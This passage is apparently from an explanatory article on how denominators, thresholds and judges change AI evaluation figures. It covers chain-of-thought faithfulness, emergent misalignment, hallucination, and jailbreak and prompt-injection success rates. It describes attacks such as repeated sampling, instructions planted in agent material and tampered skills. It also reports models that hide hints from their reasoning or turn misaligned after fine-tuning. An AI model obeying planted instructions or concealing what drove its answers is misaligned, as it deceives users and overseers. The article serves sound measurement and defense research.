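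*CRoS* (2026), which describes a training method for more faithful reasoning, uses open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer by accident. It also counts only cases in which the model was right without the hint and then switched to the hinted wrong answer. Young's denominator includes cases in which the model was wrong to begin with and moved to a different wrong answer. The stricter denominator gives better evidence that the hint caused the switch, but it restricts the test to questions the model can answer, and its reasoning may be more faithful on those.

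All these rates can mislead because they leave out how often a hint works. Qwen3.5-27B followed the hint in 1,308 of the 2,490 hinted runs planned for each model, and OLMo-3-7B in only 580. By Sonnet's verdicts, Qwen acknowledged the hint in 68.3% of the runs where it followed one, compared with 56.9% for OLMo, which makes Qwen the more faithful by this measure. But Qwen followed a hint without acknowledging it in about 17% of all its hinted runs, and OLMo in about 10%. The conditional rate is useful for judging how openly a model acknowledges a hint it has followed, while the rate over all runs, which favors OLMo, is better for estimating how often a model will follow a hint without acknowledging it.

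### Faithful by another test

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reject the premise that reasoning has to mention a hint to be faithful. They argue that written reasoning is a compressed account of a very complicated computation, so a missing hint may mean only that the account is incomplete. They tested three small models. In every setting, the usual rule classed the reasoning as unfaithful in at least 80% of the cases where the hint had influenced the answer. They then applied two other tests to the reasoning that had failed.

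One test replaces the reasoning with three dots and checks whether the model's answer changes. If it does, the reasoning mattered and counts as faithful. In many settings more than 20% of the failed cases passed this test, and in one setting 60% did. The other test trains the model to forget one step of its reasoning at a time and checks whether its answer changes. In every setting, at least half of the eligible cases from Llama-3.2-3B passed this second test.

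These results show that the tests disagree, but they are weaker evidence that the usual rule is mistaken. Reasoning can influence an answer without revealing that a professor's opinion influenced it too. The forgetting test is also lenient, because reasoning passes if any one step matters, so longer reasoning has more chances to pass. The test can be used only where the model gives the same answer with and without its reasoning, so its result is also a conditional rate.

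Zaman and Srivastava also sampled each model's reasoning many times and calculated the chance that at least one of $k$ samples mentions the hint, counting only samples that switched to the hinted answer. With a professor's opinion as the hint, this rate reached nearly 90% for gemma-3-4b at 16 samples. They take the rise as a sign that single samples leave the hint out for lack of room. But the rate rises with $k$ whenever the single-sample rate is above zero, so the rise alone is weak evidence for that explanation. Their better evidence is that the rate barely moved for hints in metadata or visual markers, which suggests that the models almost never mention those. Even if they are right, a person monitoring a deployed model usually reads only one sample.

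The tests can be compared with human labels. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) measured how well various scores separate reasoning that annotators labeled unfaithful from reasoning they labeled faithful. It used AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random unfaithful example as more suspicious than a random faithful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A language-model judge scored 0.782. Checking only whether the final answer was wrong scored 0.696, which equaled or beat every purpose-built metric, because 69% of the labeled unfaithfulness occurred on wrong answers.

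The standard test, which removes reasoning steps, did worse than chance because it tended to rank the examples in the wrong order. This result favors judges that read the text over tests that delete parts of it. Human annotators also read the text, so they may miss the same things a judge misses. But Angdembay and colleagues found the same reversed ranking on hinted examples that they had labeled by experiment instead of by reading. On wrong answers, where most of the problems occurred, the judge's AUROC fell to 0.679 and no metric was detectably better than chance.

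### The dispute over normalizing Lanham's measure

An earlier argument about faithfulness concerned normalization. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues proposed measuring unfaithfulness as the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning. If the answer never changes, the model apparently didn't need the reasoning, which may be a justification made up afterwards. In a family of Anthropic models, this share fell as models grew to 13 billion parameters, then rose again. They concluded that only models in a middle range of ability reason faithfully.

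Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, suspected that the left arm of the V came from something else. A weak model may favor a certain letter, such as A, whatever the question is. It then gives the same answer with and without reasoning, but not because it has made up its mind about the subject. They measured this habit by shuffling the options and checking how often the model picked the same letter again without reasoning. They then divided by it:

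$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{\text{share with the same answer with and without reasoning}}{\text{share with the same letter after shuffling}}$$

In the Pythia models, which have up to 2.8 billion parameters, unfaithfulness plotted against model size formed a V on the original measure and a much shallower V on the normalized one. In the Llama 2 models, unfaithfulness rose with size on both measures. Normalization therefore preserved the evidence that large models are less faithful by this definition, but removed most of the evidence that very small models are also unfaithful.

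But normalization created a new problem. The original measure had almost no relation to accuracy, with an $R^2$ of 0.025, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The normalized measure had an $R^2$ of 0.740. Bentham and colleagues conclude that it may be little more than accuracy in disguise. Three invented models suggest that the formula itself produces part of this relation:

| Model, on four-option questions | Same answer with and without reasoning | Same letter after shuffling | Normalized score |
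|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Guesses at random | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| Knows every answer without reasoning | 100% | 25% | 4 |

The correction gives the two ignorant models the same score, as Bentham and colleagues intended. The knowledgeable model picks the right answer wherever it appears, and a random shuffle leaves that answer in the same position only a quarter of the time. The denominator therefore shrinks as accuracy rises, which gives the knowledgeable model a high score.

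Neither version shows whether the knowledgeable model is unfaithful. The model could write down exactly the considerations that led to its answer and still score 4, because it would have reached the same answer without writing any reasoning. Lanham's measure detects whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, not whether that reasoning accurately reports how the model reached the answer.

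### Misaligned answers and the coherence filter

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model only on insecure code could lead it to praise dictators or recommend crimes in reply to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and most measure it as Betley and colleagues did. A judge, usually another language model, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and, separately, for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50.

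Researchers use the coherence filter because fine-tuning can damage a model until it produces nonsense, and a judge may give nonsense a low alignment score. Without the filter, a broken model could be mistaken for a malicious one. The rule leaves open whether incoherent answers stay in the denominator, and researchers have done both.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, drop them. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 harmless examples of unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture, to see whether merely unusual data could cause misalignment. They generated 150 answers to each of eight questions, or 1,200 in all. Of these, 918 were coherent, and 54 of the coherent answers were misaligned:

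$$\frac{54}{918} = 5.9\% \qquad\qquad \frac{54}{1200} = 4.5\%$$

A second model, fine-tuned on harmless answers about subjects such as manure and stool samples, gave 47 misaligned answers among 1,039 coherent ones. That is 4.5% of coherent answers and 3.9% of all answers. The first model's rate is 1.4 points higher among coherent answers but 0.6 points higher among all answers. More than half of the 1.4-point gap therefore arises because the first model produced fewer coherent answers.

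Gupta and colleagues also rescored the same answers with different judges and different treatments of the boundary. A judge can report its single most probable score, or researchers can average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability that the judge gave it. The table shows the share of answers that each method counts as misaligned:

| Judge and method | Unpopular tastes | Manure and similar subjects |
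|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, single score, boundary excluded | 3.72% | 3.15% |
| GPT-4o mini, single score, boundary included | 9.62% | 6.78% |
| GPT-4o mini, weighted average | 5.88% | 4.52% |
| GPT-5 mini, single score, boundary excluded | 8.02% | 5.18% |
| GPT-5 mini, single score, boundary included | 12.87% | 7.18% |

Counting a score of exactly 30 as misaligned more than doubles one of the rates. Judges tend to write round numbers, so many answers score exactly 30. For a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on legal data, counting those answers as misaligned raised the rate from 26.87% to 42.00%. With a weighted average, which rarely falls exactly on 30, the rate was 32.71% either way.

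The two models rank the same in all five rows, but the gap between them ranges from 0.6 to 5.7 points. The choice of row matters more for comparisons with other studies. Gupta and colleagues note that 5.88% is comparable to the 4.01% that another group reported after training on deliberately misaligned code. In the first row, the rate for the harmless data would be slightly below 4.01% instead of above it, though the 4.01% would presumably change too if someone rescored it.

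### When the two denominators move in opposite directions

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, keeps incoherent answers in the denominator. One experiment shows how much results can differ depending on whether these answers are kept or excluded. Nadaf recorded how the internal activity of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct changes when a prompt describes the speaker as reckless instead of careful. Adding this difference to the ordinary model's activity, with no fine-tuning, made its answers misaligned. The strength of the addition, or dose, is a fraction of the typical size of the model's activity.

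As the dose rose from 0.10 to 0.30, misaligned answers went from none to 45.4% of all answers, and 98.1% of answers were still coherent at 0.30. At a dose of 0.50, only 4.7% of answers were coherent, and 87.4% of those were misaligned, up from roughly 46% at 0.30. The misalignment rate over all answers fell to 5.4%, even though the model had not recovered.

Either figure can mislead on its own. The model had mostly stopped producing sentences that anyone could judge, so the low rate of 5.4% is not necessarily good news. The 87.4% is based on about 33 of 700 answers, which may not resemble those a working model would have given, so it does not necessarily show that the model is dangerous. Nadaf avoided both problems by deciding before the experiment to fit the trend only up to a dose of 0.30. Other studies need to report the share of coherent answers alongside either rate.

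The share of answers that are both coherent and misaligned (5.4%) is higher than the share that are coherent (4.7%) because the two figures are calculated differently. Nadaf sorts the prompts into 83 groups and reports the 5.4% as a macro average over the groups, while the 4.7% is pooled over all answers. Pooling the misaligned answers as well gives about 29 out of 700, or 4.1%.

Nadaf's project analyzed the same 7,000 answers again, this time using a pooled average and keeping answers on topics close to the fine-tuned models' training data, which the first analysis had excluded. At a dose of 0.30, the first analysis gives 45.4% and the second gives 58.3%. Pooling gives a lot of weight to the eight questions that most studies of emergent misalignment use, because the 700 answers at each dose appear to include 50 for each of those questions and only four for each of 75 others. The eight questions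 would then supply 57% of the answers but fewer than 10% of the groups. Pooling alone makes the trend 1.16 times as steep, and both changes together make it about 1.34 times as steep, so pooling accounts for roughly half of the difference.

Nadaf notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on those eight questions, which they had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 that they had preregistered.

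### Measuring the change from the original model

A rate measured after fine-tuning includes whatever misbehavior the model showed before. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, therefore built a benchmark that tests each model before and after. It covers eight kinds of behavior, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, with 3,202 test items. If $r$ is the rate of a behavior before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate afterwards, the score is

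$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

This divides the rise by the headroom, as in the earlier invented example of two training methods, except that here a higher number is worse. The argument for this is that a behavior that starts at 70% can rise by only 30 points, so raw differences would make it look stable. But dividing by the headroom can also make a moderate rise look dramatic. Gemma-4-31B has a deception score of 0.425, more than five times its average over all behaviors. Starting rates for deception were between 46% and 70%, so this score means a rise of only about 13 to 23 points. Domingues and colleagues warn readers about this and also publish the raw differences.

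The formula also treats improvement and deterioration differently. A behavior that rises from 90% to 100% scores 1, the worst possible value, while one that falls from 90% to zero scores −9. One large improvement could therefore hide a serious deterioration in an average over several behaviors, although the improvements in the paper's main results were tiny.

Whether refusals count in the denominator depends on the behavior being measured. When the good response is to decline, as with requests for dangerous information, refusals count as coherent, harmless answers. They are excluded when the test compares an answer with a known fact, as with hallucination. Suppose a model gives 100 coherent responses, of which 40 are refusals and 30 are bad. Its rate of bad responses is 30% if refusals are included and 50% if they are excluded. Both treatments are reasonable for their purpose, but the rates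 in two columns of the results may have different denominators.

Every score excludes incoherent answers, and fine-tuning made every model less coherent. The share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and by 0.1 points for Qwen3.8-27B. Domingues and colleagues point out that when many answers are excluded, the rest may be a skewed sample. Next to each score, they report the changes in coherence, refusals and general ability.

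They also test whether the ranking of the models depends on the thresholds. The benchmark's default is the usual pair of 30 and 50. They recompute the ranking with coherence thresholds of 30, 50 and 70 and misalignment thresholds of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and calculate the rank correlation between each of the 15 combinations and the default. This is a good check on the claim that one model is more susceptible than another, but the misalignment rates could still vary greatly with the thresholds even if the rank correlation were perfect.

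Finally, Domingues and colleagues asked the same 104 fine-tuned models the eight usual questions, with the same judges and thresholds. The models wrote new answers, so this is a new experiment rather than a rescoring. The single rate from the eight questions tracked the benchmark's average score well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but the two measures put 21% of the pairs of training datasets in opposite orders. The eight models trained on insecure code had an average rate of zero on the eight questions, yet their score for discrimination was 0.18. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the benchmark measures change while the eight questions measure only the final state.

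### Three hallucination rates from one table

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Measuring how often it happens requires a decision about questions that the model declines to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) publishes enough detail to compare the options. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly and declined the other 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly and declined 1%. These figures give three different error rates:

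| Wrong answers as a share of | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 26% | 75% |
| Questions attempted | 26/48 = 54% | 75/99 = 76% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 26/78 = 33% | 75/76 = 99% |

The newer model has a lower error rate than o4-mini on all three measures, but the size of the difference depends on the denominator. Its error rate is about a third of o4-mini's over all questions and over questions not answered correctly, and about seven tenths over questions attempted. o4-mini's accuracy is two points higher. OpenAI argues that scoreboards based on accuracy encourage this kind of guessing, because a wrong answer scores no worse than saying "I don't know".

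The error rate over all questions is useful to readers who want to know how many false answers they will receive per hundred questions, but a model can bring it to zero by refusing everything. The rate over attempted questions is useful to readers deciding how far to trust an answer the model gives. By this measure, even the newer model was wrong more often than right. However, a model can score very well on this measure by answering only a handful of easy questions.

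The rate over questions not answered correctly measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of admitting ignorance, when it doesn't give the right one. It separates bluffing from knowledge, so a small model can score well by admitting that it doesn't know. Readers will easily mistake this rate for the share of answers that are false. The 99% figure for o4-mini means that when it didn't give the right answer, it almost always gave a wrong one, not that 99% of its answers were wrong.

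### How a knowledgeable model gets a high hallucination rate

The testing company Artificial Analysis uses this last denominator in AA-Omniscience, a test of specialist knowledge in fields such as law, health and software. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe four grades. Let $c$ be the number of correct answers, $p$ partially correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ not attempted. The company reports

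$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a} \qquad\qquad \text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

A partially correct answer is accurate but not precise enough, such as "25" when the right answer is 24.8. It counts in the denominator of the hallucination rate but not as a hallucination. OpenAI's table has no such category, so for SimpleQA the formula reduces to the last row of the table.

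On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of Artificial Analysis' test, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers, so the model answered about 12% of questions wrongly. The hallucination rate divides those wrong answers by all the questions the model didn't answer correctly, 21% of the total, which gives about 57% (51% to 63%, allowing for rounding in the published figures). LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, has a hallucination rate of 8%.

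Of the questions that Claude Fable 5.2 answered either correctly or incorrectly, it got only about 13% wrong. Its hallucination rate is high because it guesses at more than half of the few questions it can't answer. That is a weakness, but it affects about one question in eight on this test. A reader who saw only the hallucination rates would probably trust the small model more.

Learning more can even worsen a model's hallucination rate. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and declines 9. If it then learns the answers to 5 of the questions it used to decline, it gets 84 right and 12 wrong, and declines 4. Its hallucination rate rises from 12/21 (57%) to 12/16 (75%), although it gives no new wrong answers.

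Excluding correct answers from the hallucination rate can also be an advantage. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so most models' net scores fell even though the models hadn't changed. If the invented model had answered 20 of the removed questions correctly, its accuracy would fall from 79% to 74% and its net score from 67 to 59, but its hallucination rate would stay at 57%.

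The choice of denominator can also reverse a ranking of real models. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% and a net score of 4.8, which implies that about 31% of its answers were wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, which implies that about 22% were wrong. Haiku looks better on hallucination rate, at 26% against about 49% for Opus. Counting only answers graded right or wrong, Haiku looks worse, with about 58% wrong against 46% for Opus.

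Jackson and colleagues designed the net score to combine knowledge and restraint, and they chose to have each wrong answer subtract as much as each right answer adds. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. No model came close to doing that, since even the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions.

On the net score, Opus beats Haiku by about 11 points. If the penalty for a wrong answer were slightly more than twice the reward for a right one, Haiku would be ahead. A lawyer who files citations without checking them might well want the larger penalty, while someone who verifies every answer could reasonably prefer Opus.

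## Attack success rates: repeated tries, eligible attempts and judges

A hallucination test usually asks a model each question once. People who want harmful output can ask repeatedly, so researchers who measure attack success rates must decide how many tries to allow. They must also decide which attempts to count in the denominator and who judges whether an attempt worked.

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that studies report attack success rate (ASR) as the share of goals achieved, although the name suggests the share of attacks that succeed. Researchers can therefore raise an ASR by making goals easier to achieve, for example by allowing more tries, without improving the attack.

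### 392 tries against one

The clearest case is the comparison of 89% with 31% from the opening section. Huang and colleagues published it in 2023, when they introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation and compared it with GCG, a leading attack at the time, on Llama 2 13B Chat. They ran GCG for 500 steps on each goal, then generated and judged a single response. For their own attack, they sampled 392 responses per goal, eight at each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most promising response, which the judge then assessed.

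The 89% may be lower than the share of goals with at least one success in 392 tries, because the scoring model could pick a failed response when a successful one was available. In their own tests, Chouldechova and colleagues found that using the scoring model instead of the judge to pick the response lowered the rate only modestly, so they treat the two as equivalent. Even weak attacks look strong with 392 tries, because a goal with a 1% chance of success on each independent try has a 98% chance of at least one success.

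They suggest a closer comparison, which would count GCG as successful if any of 392 of its 500 intermediate versions succeeded. This would equalize the number of tries but not necessarily the amount of computation. An analyst worried about attackers with little computing power might prefer to equalize computation instead.

Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition. They used the same 100 goals, took 49 responses at each setting, and added settings with a higher temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. On the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the at-least-one-of-49 rate rose as the output became more random.

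The two rates diverged because randomness lowered the chance of success on many goals but created a small chance on others where attacks had almost never succeeded. Spreading the same average chance of success over more goals raised the rate for repeated tries, as it did for the invented erratic model earlier.

Huang and colleagues claim that models are more vulnerable at certain settings, meaning that a single attempt is more likely to succeed. The steady one-shot rate partly contradicts this. The evidence against their claim is weaker for the 7B model, whose one-shot rate rose more noticeably with temperature, so the settings probably made some difference by themselves on that model.

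### Asking again as a baseline

Chouldechova and colleagues then checked whether elaborate jailbreaks do better than repeating the plain request. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models, counting a goal as achieved if any of about 50 tries worked, but their baseline, the plain request, got one try. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline succeeded on 31% of 160 goals, while the best jailbreak reached 88%, give or take 4 points. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain request 50 tries at a high temperature, it succeeded on 83%. Most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 60% on Llama 2.

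They caution that 83% and 88% are not directly comparable because they didn't have Chu and colleagues' judge, though they expect the two judges to agree on most responses. Another reason for caution is that some of the 160 requests are harmless, like the one about dating apps, so a model that eventually answers them hasn't done anything unsafe.

Judging errors also accumulate over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of failed responses, and its errors are independent, then a goal that never succeeds still has a 39% chance of counting as a success after 50 tries:

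$$1-(1-0.01)^{50} \approx 0.39$$

The jailbreaks also had about 50 tries, so they benefited from such errors too. But very random output may confuse a judge more often than ordinary text does, so the experiment doesn't prove that the jailbreaks add almost nothing. It does show that a one-shot baseline is too weak for a jailbreak with 50 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports an at-least-one-of-k rate compare it with k repetitions of the plain request.

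### One try and three on current models

Those experiments all used old models. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) report one-try and three-try success rates for seven newer ones in *On Task, Off Track*. They studied prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that a model reads on a user's behalf. For each of about 1,400 language tasks, such as answering a question from a document, they fixed three planted instructions in advance and used the same ones for every model. ASR@1 is the share of all attempts that succeeded, and ASR@3 is the share of tasks on which at least one of the three attempts succeeded. An attempt counted only if the model did not make the same error without the attack.

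Some instructions sought a wrong answer to the user's question and others sought a harmful one. Both kinds asked for something close to a legitimate answer. As a baseline, the researchers also used instructions with fixed goals unrelated to the task, such as inserting an advertisement. The results, in percent, were:

| Model | Wrong answer, one try | Wrong answer, any of three | Harmful answer, one try | Harmful answer, any of three | Unrelated goal, any of three |
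|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27.1 | 51.3 | 16.7 | 32.8 | 15.5 |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 17.8 | 36.7 | 8.5 | 18.4 | 3.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.4 | 36.2 | 6.2 | 14.5 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.9 | 33.0 | 6.3 | 13.9 | 0.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 15.2 | 35.7 | 5.1 | 12.7 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.6 | 19.2 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.7 | 9.6 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 0.3 |

For wrong and harmful answers, the three-try rate is between 1.9 and 2.9 times the one-try rate. The maximum is three times, which would require every success to be on a different task. The ranking hardly changes. For wrong answers, only GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 swap places, because GPT-5.6 Sol's successes are concentrated on fewer tasks. Their one-try rates differ by only 0.7 points, which could easily be chance.

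The attacker's goal affected success rates much more than the number of tries did. Attacks on Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers trained to resist prompt injection, succeeded on 3.2% of tasks when the goal was unrelated and on 36.7% when it was a wrong answer. For every model, one try at a wrong answer succeeded more often than three tries at an unrelated goal. Claude Opus 5 had the third-highest rate on unrelated goals but the second-lowest on wrong answers. However, human reviewers agreed that only 91% of a sample of the "wrong" answers for language tasks were wrong and that only 87% of the "harmful" ones were harmful.

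Gong and colleagues also tested the models as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. In these tests, ASR@1 covers one preselected attempt for each place where an instruction was planted, instead of all three. The two versions of ASR@1 should agree on average, but the agent version is noisier. On one set of agent tasks, GLM-5.3's rates for unrelated goals were 0.7% with one try and 4.4% with three. This sixfold rise would be impossible if the one-try rate covered all three attempts.

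### Attackers who keep trying

A good reason to report success over many tries is that someone who wants instructions for a crime needs only one useful answer and can ignore the failures. If that person can realistically make 392 tries, the rate of at least one success in 392 tries is the right one to estimate, and the single-try rate understates the danger.

Chouldechova and colleagues' critique is compatible with this. They ask researchers to specify the attacker's resources and constraints, which can include a large number of tries. They object when researchers give one attack hundreds of tries and another only one, then attribute the difference in success rates to the attacks themselves.

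But a many-tries rate is right only for attackers who can recognize a success and keep trying. For a novice who can't tell a working technical procedure from a plausible but useless one, Huang and colleagues' method of having a program pick one response is more realistic than counting any success among the 392. A company that suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests may stop an attacker long before the 392nd try, and an agent may read a planted email only once.

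A company that expects a million attack attempts of a certain kind can use the one-shot rate to estimate how many will succeed, and an at-least-one-of-k rate to estimate how many goals a persistent attacker could achieve with up to k tries at each. Researchers who save the result of every attempt can report both rates.

### Attacks that the agent never read

Some attacks on agents fail because the agent never encounters them. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *METAPI*, turned three existing tests of ordinary agent tasks into tests of prompt injection. They recorded an agent doing each task without an attack, then planted instructions in material the agent had read. When they reran the task with a defense, the agent sometimes took a different route and never opened that material.

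They report two rates. If $N$ is the number of attacks, $S$ the number that succeeded, and $U$ the number that the agent is confirmed never to have reached, then

$$\text{net ASR} = \frac{S}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{effective ASR} = \frac{S}{N-U}$$

Both denominators include attacks that the defense blocked after the agent reached them, attacks that failed for technical reasons, and attacks where nobody knows whether the agent reached them.

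AppWorld, one of the three tests, simulates a personal assistant that uses shopping, email and payment apps. These are the results for 48 attacks on it, with no defense and with six of the eight defenses that the researchers tested:

| Defense | Successes | Attacks left after removing those never reached | Net ASR | Effective ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 41 | 50.0% | 58.5% |
| PromptArmor | 17 | 48 | 35.4% | 35.4% |
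| MELON | 17 | 38 | 35.4% | 44.7% |
| DRIFT | 11 | 41 | 22.9% | 26.8% |
| Sandwiching | 10 | 36 | 20.8% | 27.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 1 | 4 | 2.1% | 25.0% |
| CaMeL | 0 | 20 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Sandwiching looks slightly better than DRIFT on net ASR and slightly worse on effective ASR. Their success counts differ by a single attack, so neither ranking is reliable. MELON and PromptArmor tie on net ASR, but MELON is 9 points worse on effective ASR.

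The largest change is for Meta-SecAlign, which ran on a small Llama model while the other defenses protected a stronger DeepSeek model. It scored only 23% on the ordinary tasks, compared with 82.5% for the undefended DeepSeek agent. Its net ASR of 2.1% is therefore probably low more because it often failed before reaching the attacks than because it resisted them. On VitaBench, a customer-service test, its net ASR of 11.8% is the lowest of seven defenses, but its effective ASR of 35.7% is the third highest.

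CaMeL's result on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, is the extreme case. With this defense, the agent completed none of the ordinary tasks and reached none of the 45 attacks. Its effective ASR is therefore undefined (0/0), while its net ASR is 0%, the same score a perfectly secure agent would get.

Wang and colleagues' program also computes a third rate, which counts only attacks with a usable verdict. For the undefended agent on Terminal-Bench, the 20 successes are 44% of all 45 attacks, 53% of the 38 that were reached, and 67% of the 30 with a usable verdict.

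Net ASR is better for comparing defenses because every defense faces the same list of attacks. Effective ASR uses a different list for each defense, and the 36 attacks left for Sandwiching and the 41 left for DRIFT may not be equally hard to resist. But net ASR can overstate the strength of a defense that merely sends the agent down a new route, where it misses the planted instructions. An attacker who learned the new route could plant instructions there. A large gap between the two rates is a warning that the test gives little evidence of how the defense handles attacks it meets.

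Gong and colleagues exclude unreached attacks by a different rule. They drop a planted instruction if the agent doesn't read the material that would contain it when doing the task without an attack. The attack therefore can't affect the denominator, although the denominator still varies from model to model. Wang and colleagues wouldn't necessarily exclude an attack that Gong and colleagues treat as unreached.

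### Attacks on completed tasks

Another option is to count only cases in which the agent finished the user's task. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that rely on skills, which are packages of instructions and files for a certain kind of work. In each of its 155 cases, the user's request was harmless but someone had tampered with the skill or its supporting files. The paper tested nine combinations of an agent program and a model, and reported the ASR both over all cases and over only those in which the agent fully completed the user's task.

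OpenAI's Codex program running GPT-5.5 has an attack success rate of 42% over all cases (65 of 155) and 35% over completed tasks (23 of 66). The rate for Codex running MiniMax-M2.7 instead rises from 34% (52 of 155) to 44% (12 of 27). These two systems are one of 10 pairs, out of 36, whose order changes between the two measures. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 has the lowest rate on both measures, and Codex with GLM-5.1 has the highest. The changes in the middle of the ranking are less certain because some of the denominators are small. For example, two fewer successes would lower MiniMax's 44% to 37%.

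The rate over completed tasks measures how often an attack succeeds while the user receives apparently good work. Such attacks are worrying because the user has little reason to investigate. They also show that agents can behave unsafely even when they complete the task, which is one reason Jin and colleagues report the rate.

However, it is a poor measure of overall safety because some attacks succeed by making the agent fail its task. In one case, a false note leads the agent to leave fraudulent invoices out of a fraud report. If the attack works, the report is wrong, so the agent has failed the original task and the case should drop out of the denominator. Among the 25 cases that use this kind of misleading context, the attack succeeded against Codex with GPT-5.5 in 16. Codex completed only 7 of the 25 tasks, and the attack succeeded in 2 of those 7.

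Attacks can also shrink the denominator by causing agents to complete fewer tasks. On a subset of 60 cases, Codex with GPT-5.4 fully completed 50% of the tasks without the tampering and 32% with it. The tasks an agent still completes under attack may be the ones the attack affected least.

### How a judge's errors enter the rate

Every rate so far depends on someone or something deciding which attempts succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues give an equation for the effect of a judge's errors on a one-shot rate. Let $\alpha$ be the true rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes (the true-positive rate), and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes (the false-positive rate). The expected result is

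$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\times\alpha + \text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$$

The equation explains the example in the opening section, where two systems with a true rate of 50% appear to have rates of 60% and 46%. On the first system, the judge recognizes 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, which gives $0.9\times0.5+0.3\times0.5=0.60$. On the second, the figures are 76% and 16%, which gives 0.46. The judge's accuracy is 80% on both systems, so reporting it wouldn't reveal the problem.

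Researchers who know the two error rates for each system can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

For the first system, this gives $(0.60-0.30)/(0.90-0.30)=0.5$, and for the second, $(0.46-0.16)/(0.76-0.16)=0.5$. Researchers need a sample of human-labeled outputs from each system to estimate the judge's error rates. The correction is unreliable if the sample is small, or if the judge flags successes only slightly more often than failures, because the denominator is then close to zero.

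Judges make different errors on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which two judges, one rule-based and one using GPT-4, often mistook a safe habit of Claude 2.1 for compliance but rarely made the same mistake with other models. Other researchers have found that language models used as judges tend to favor their own outputs.

Judges' errors can also vary by attack. Mei and colleagues found that common judges count some made-up but harmless answers as successes. Attacks that confuse the target model may produce more of these answers, and so look more effective than they are. In one comparison by Mei and colleagues, a judge that searches for set phrases gave an attack a 0% success rate on every model, while their own judge gave it rates of up to 43% on GPT models.

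Response length can also affect measured ASR. In their 2024 benchmark, HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues standardized the number of tokens each target model generates because they had found that measured ASR fell as outputs got longer. Chouldechova and colleagues doubt that this addresses the cause. Adding text to the end of a harmful answer shouldn't normally make it harmless, so they suspect that the judge's error rates change with length. A model may also start by agreeing and then refuse, in which case a judge that sees only the opening would wrongly count a success. Using one length for every model makes the comparison between them fairer, but if that length is too short, the rates could still be wrong for all of them.

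Researchers now often check their judges against human labels, but they don't always report enough detail. Gong and colleagues had three experts label 100 attempts for each type of attack, and their judge agreed with the majority on 91% to 93%. They report agreement by type of attack but not by model, so readers can't use it to correct comparisons between models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3. The agreement figures also don't apply directly to the main results. For unrelated goals, the published scores imply that roughly a quarter of the audited attempts were real successes, while no model's one-try rate for such goals was above 6%. Including extra successes in an audit is a sensible way to estimate how many the judge misses, but readers need the two error rates separately to apply the equation.

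### Conditions for a fair comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison of two ASRs is meaningful if their estimands are comparable, which they call conceptual coherence, and each ASR is a valid measurement of its estimand.

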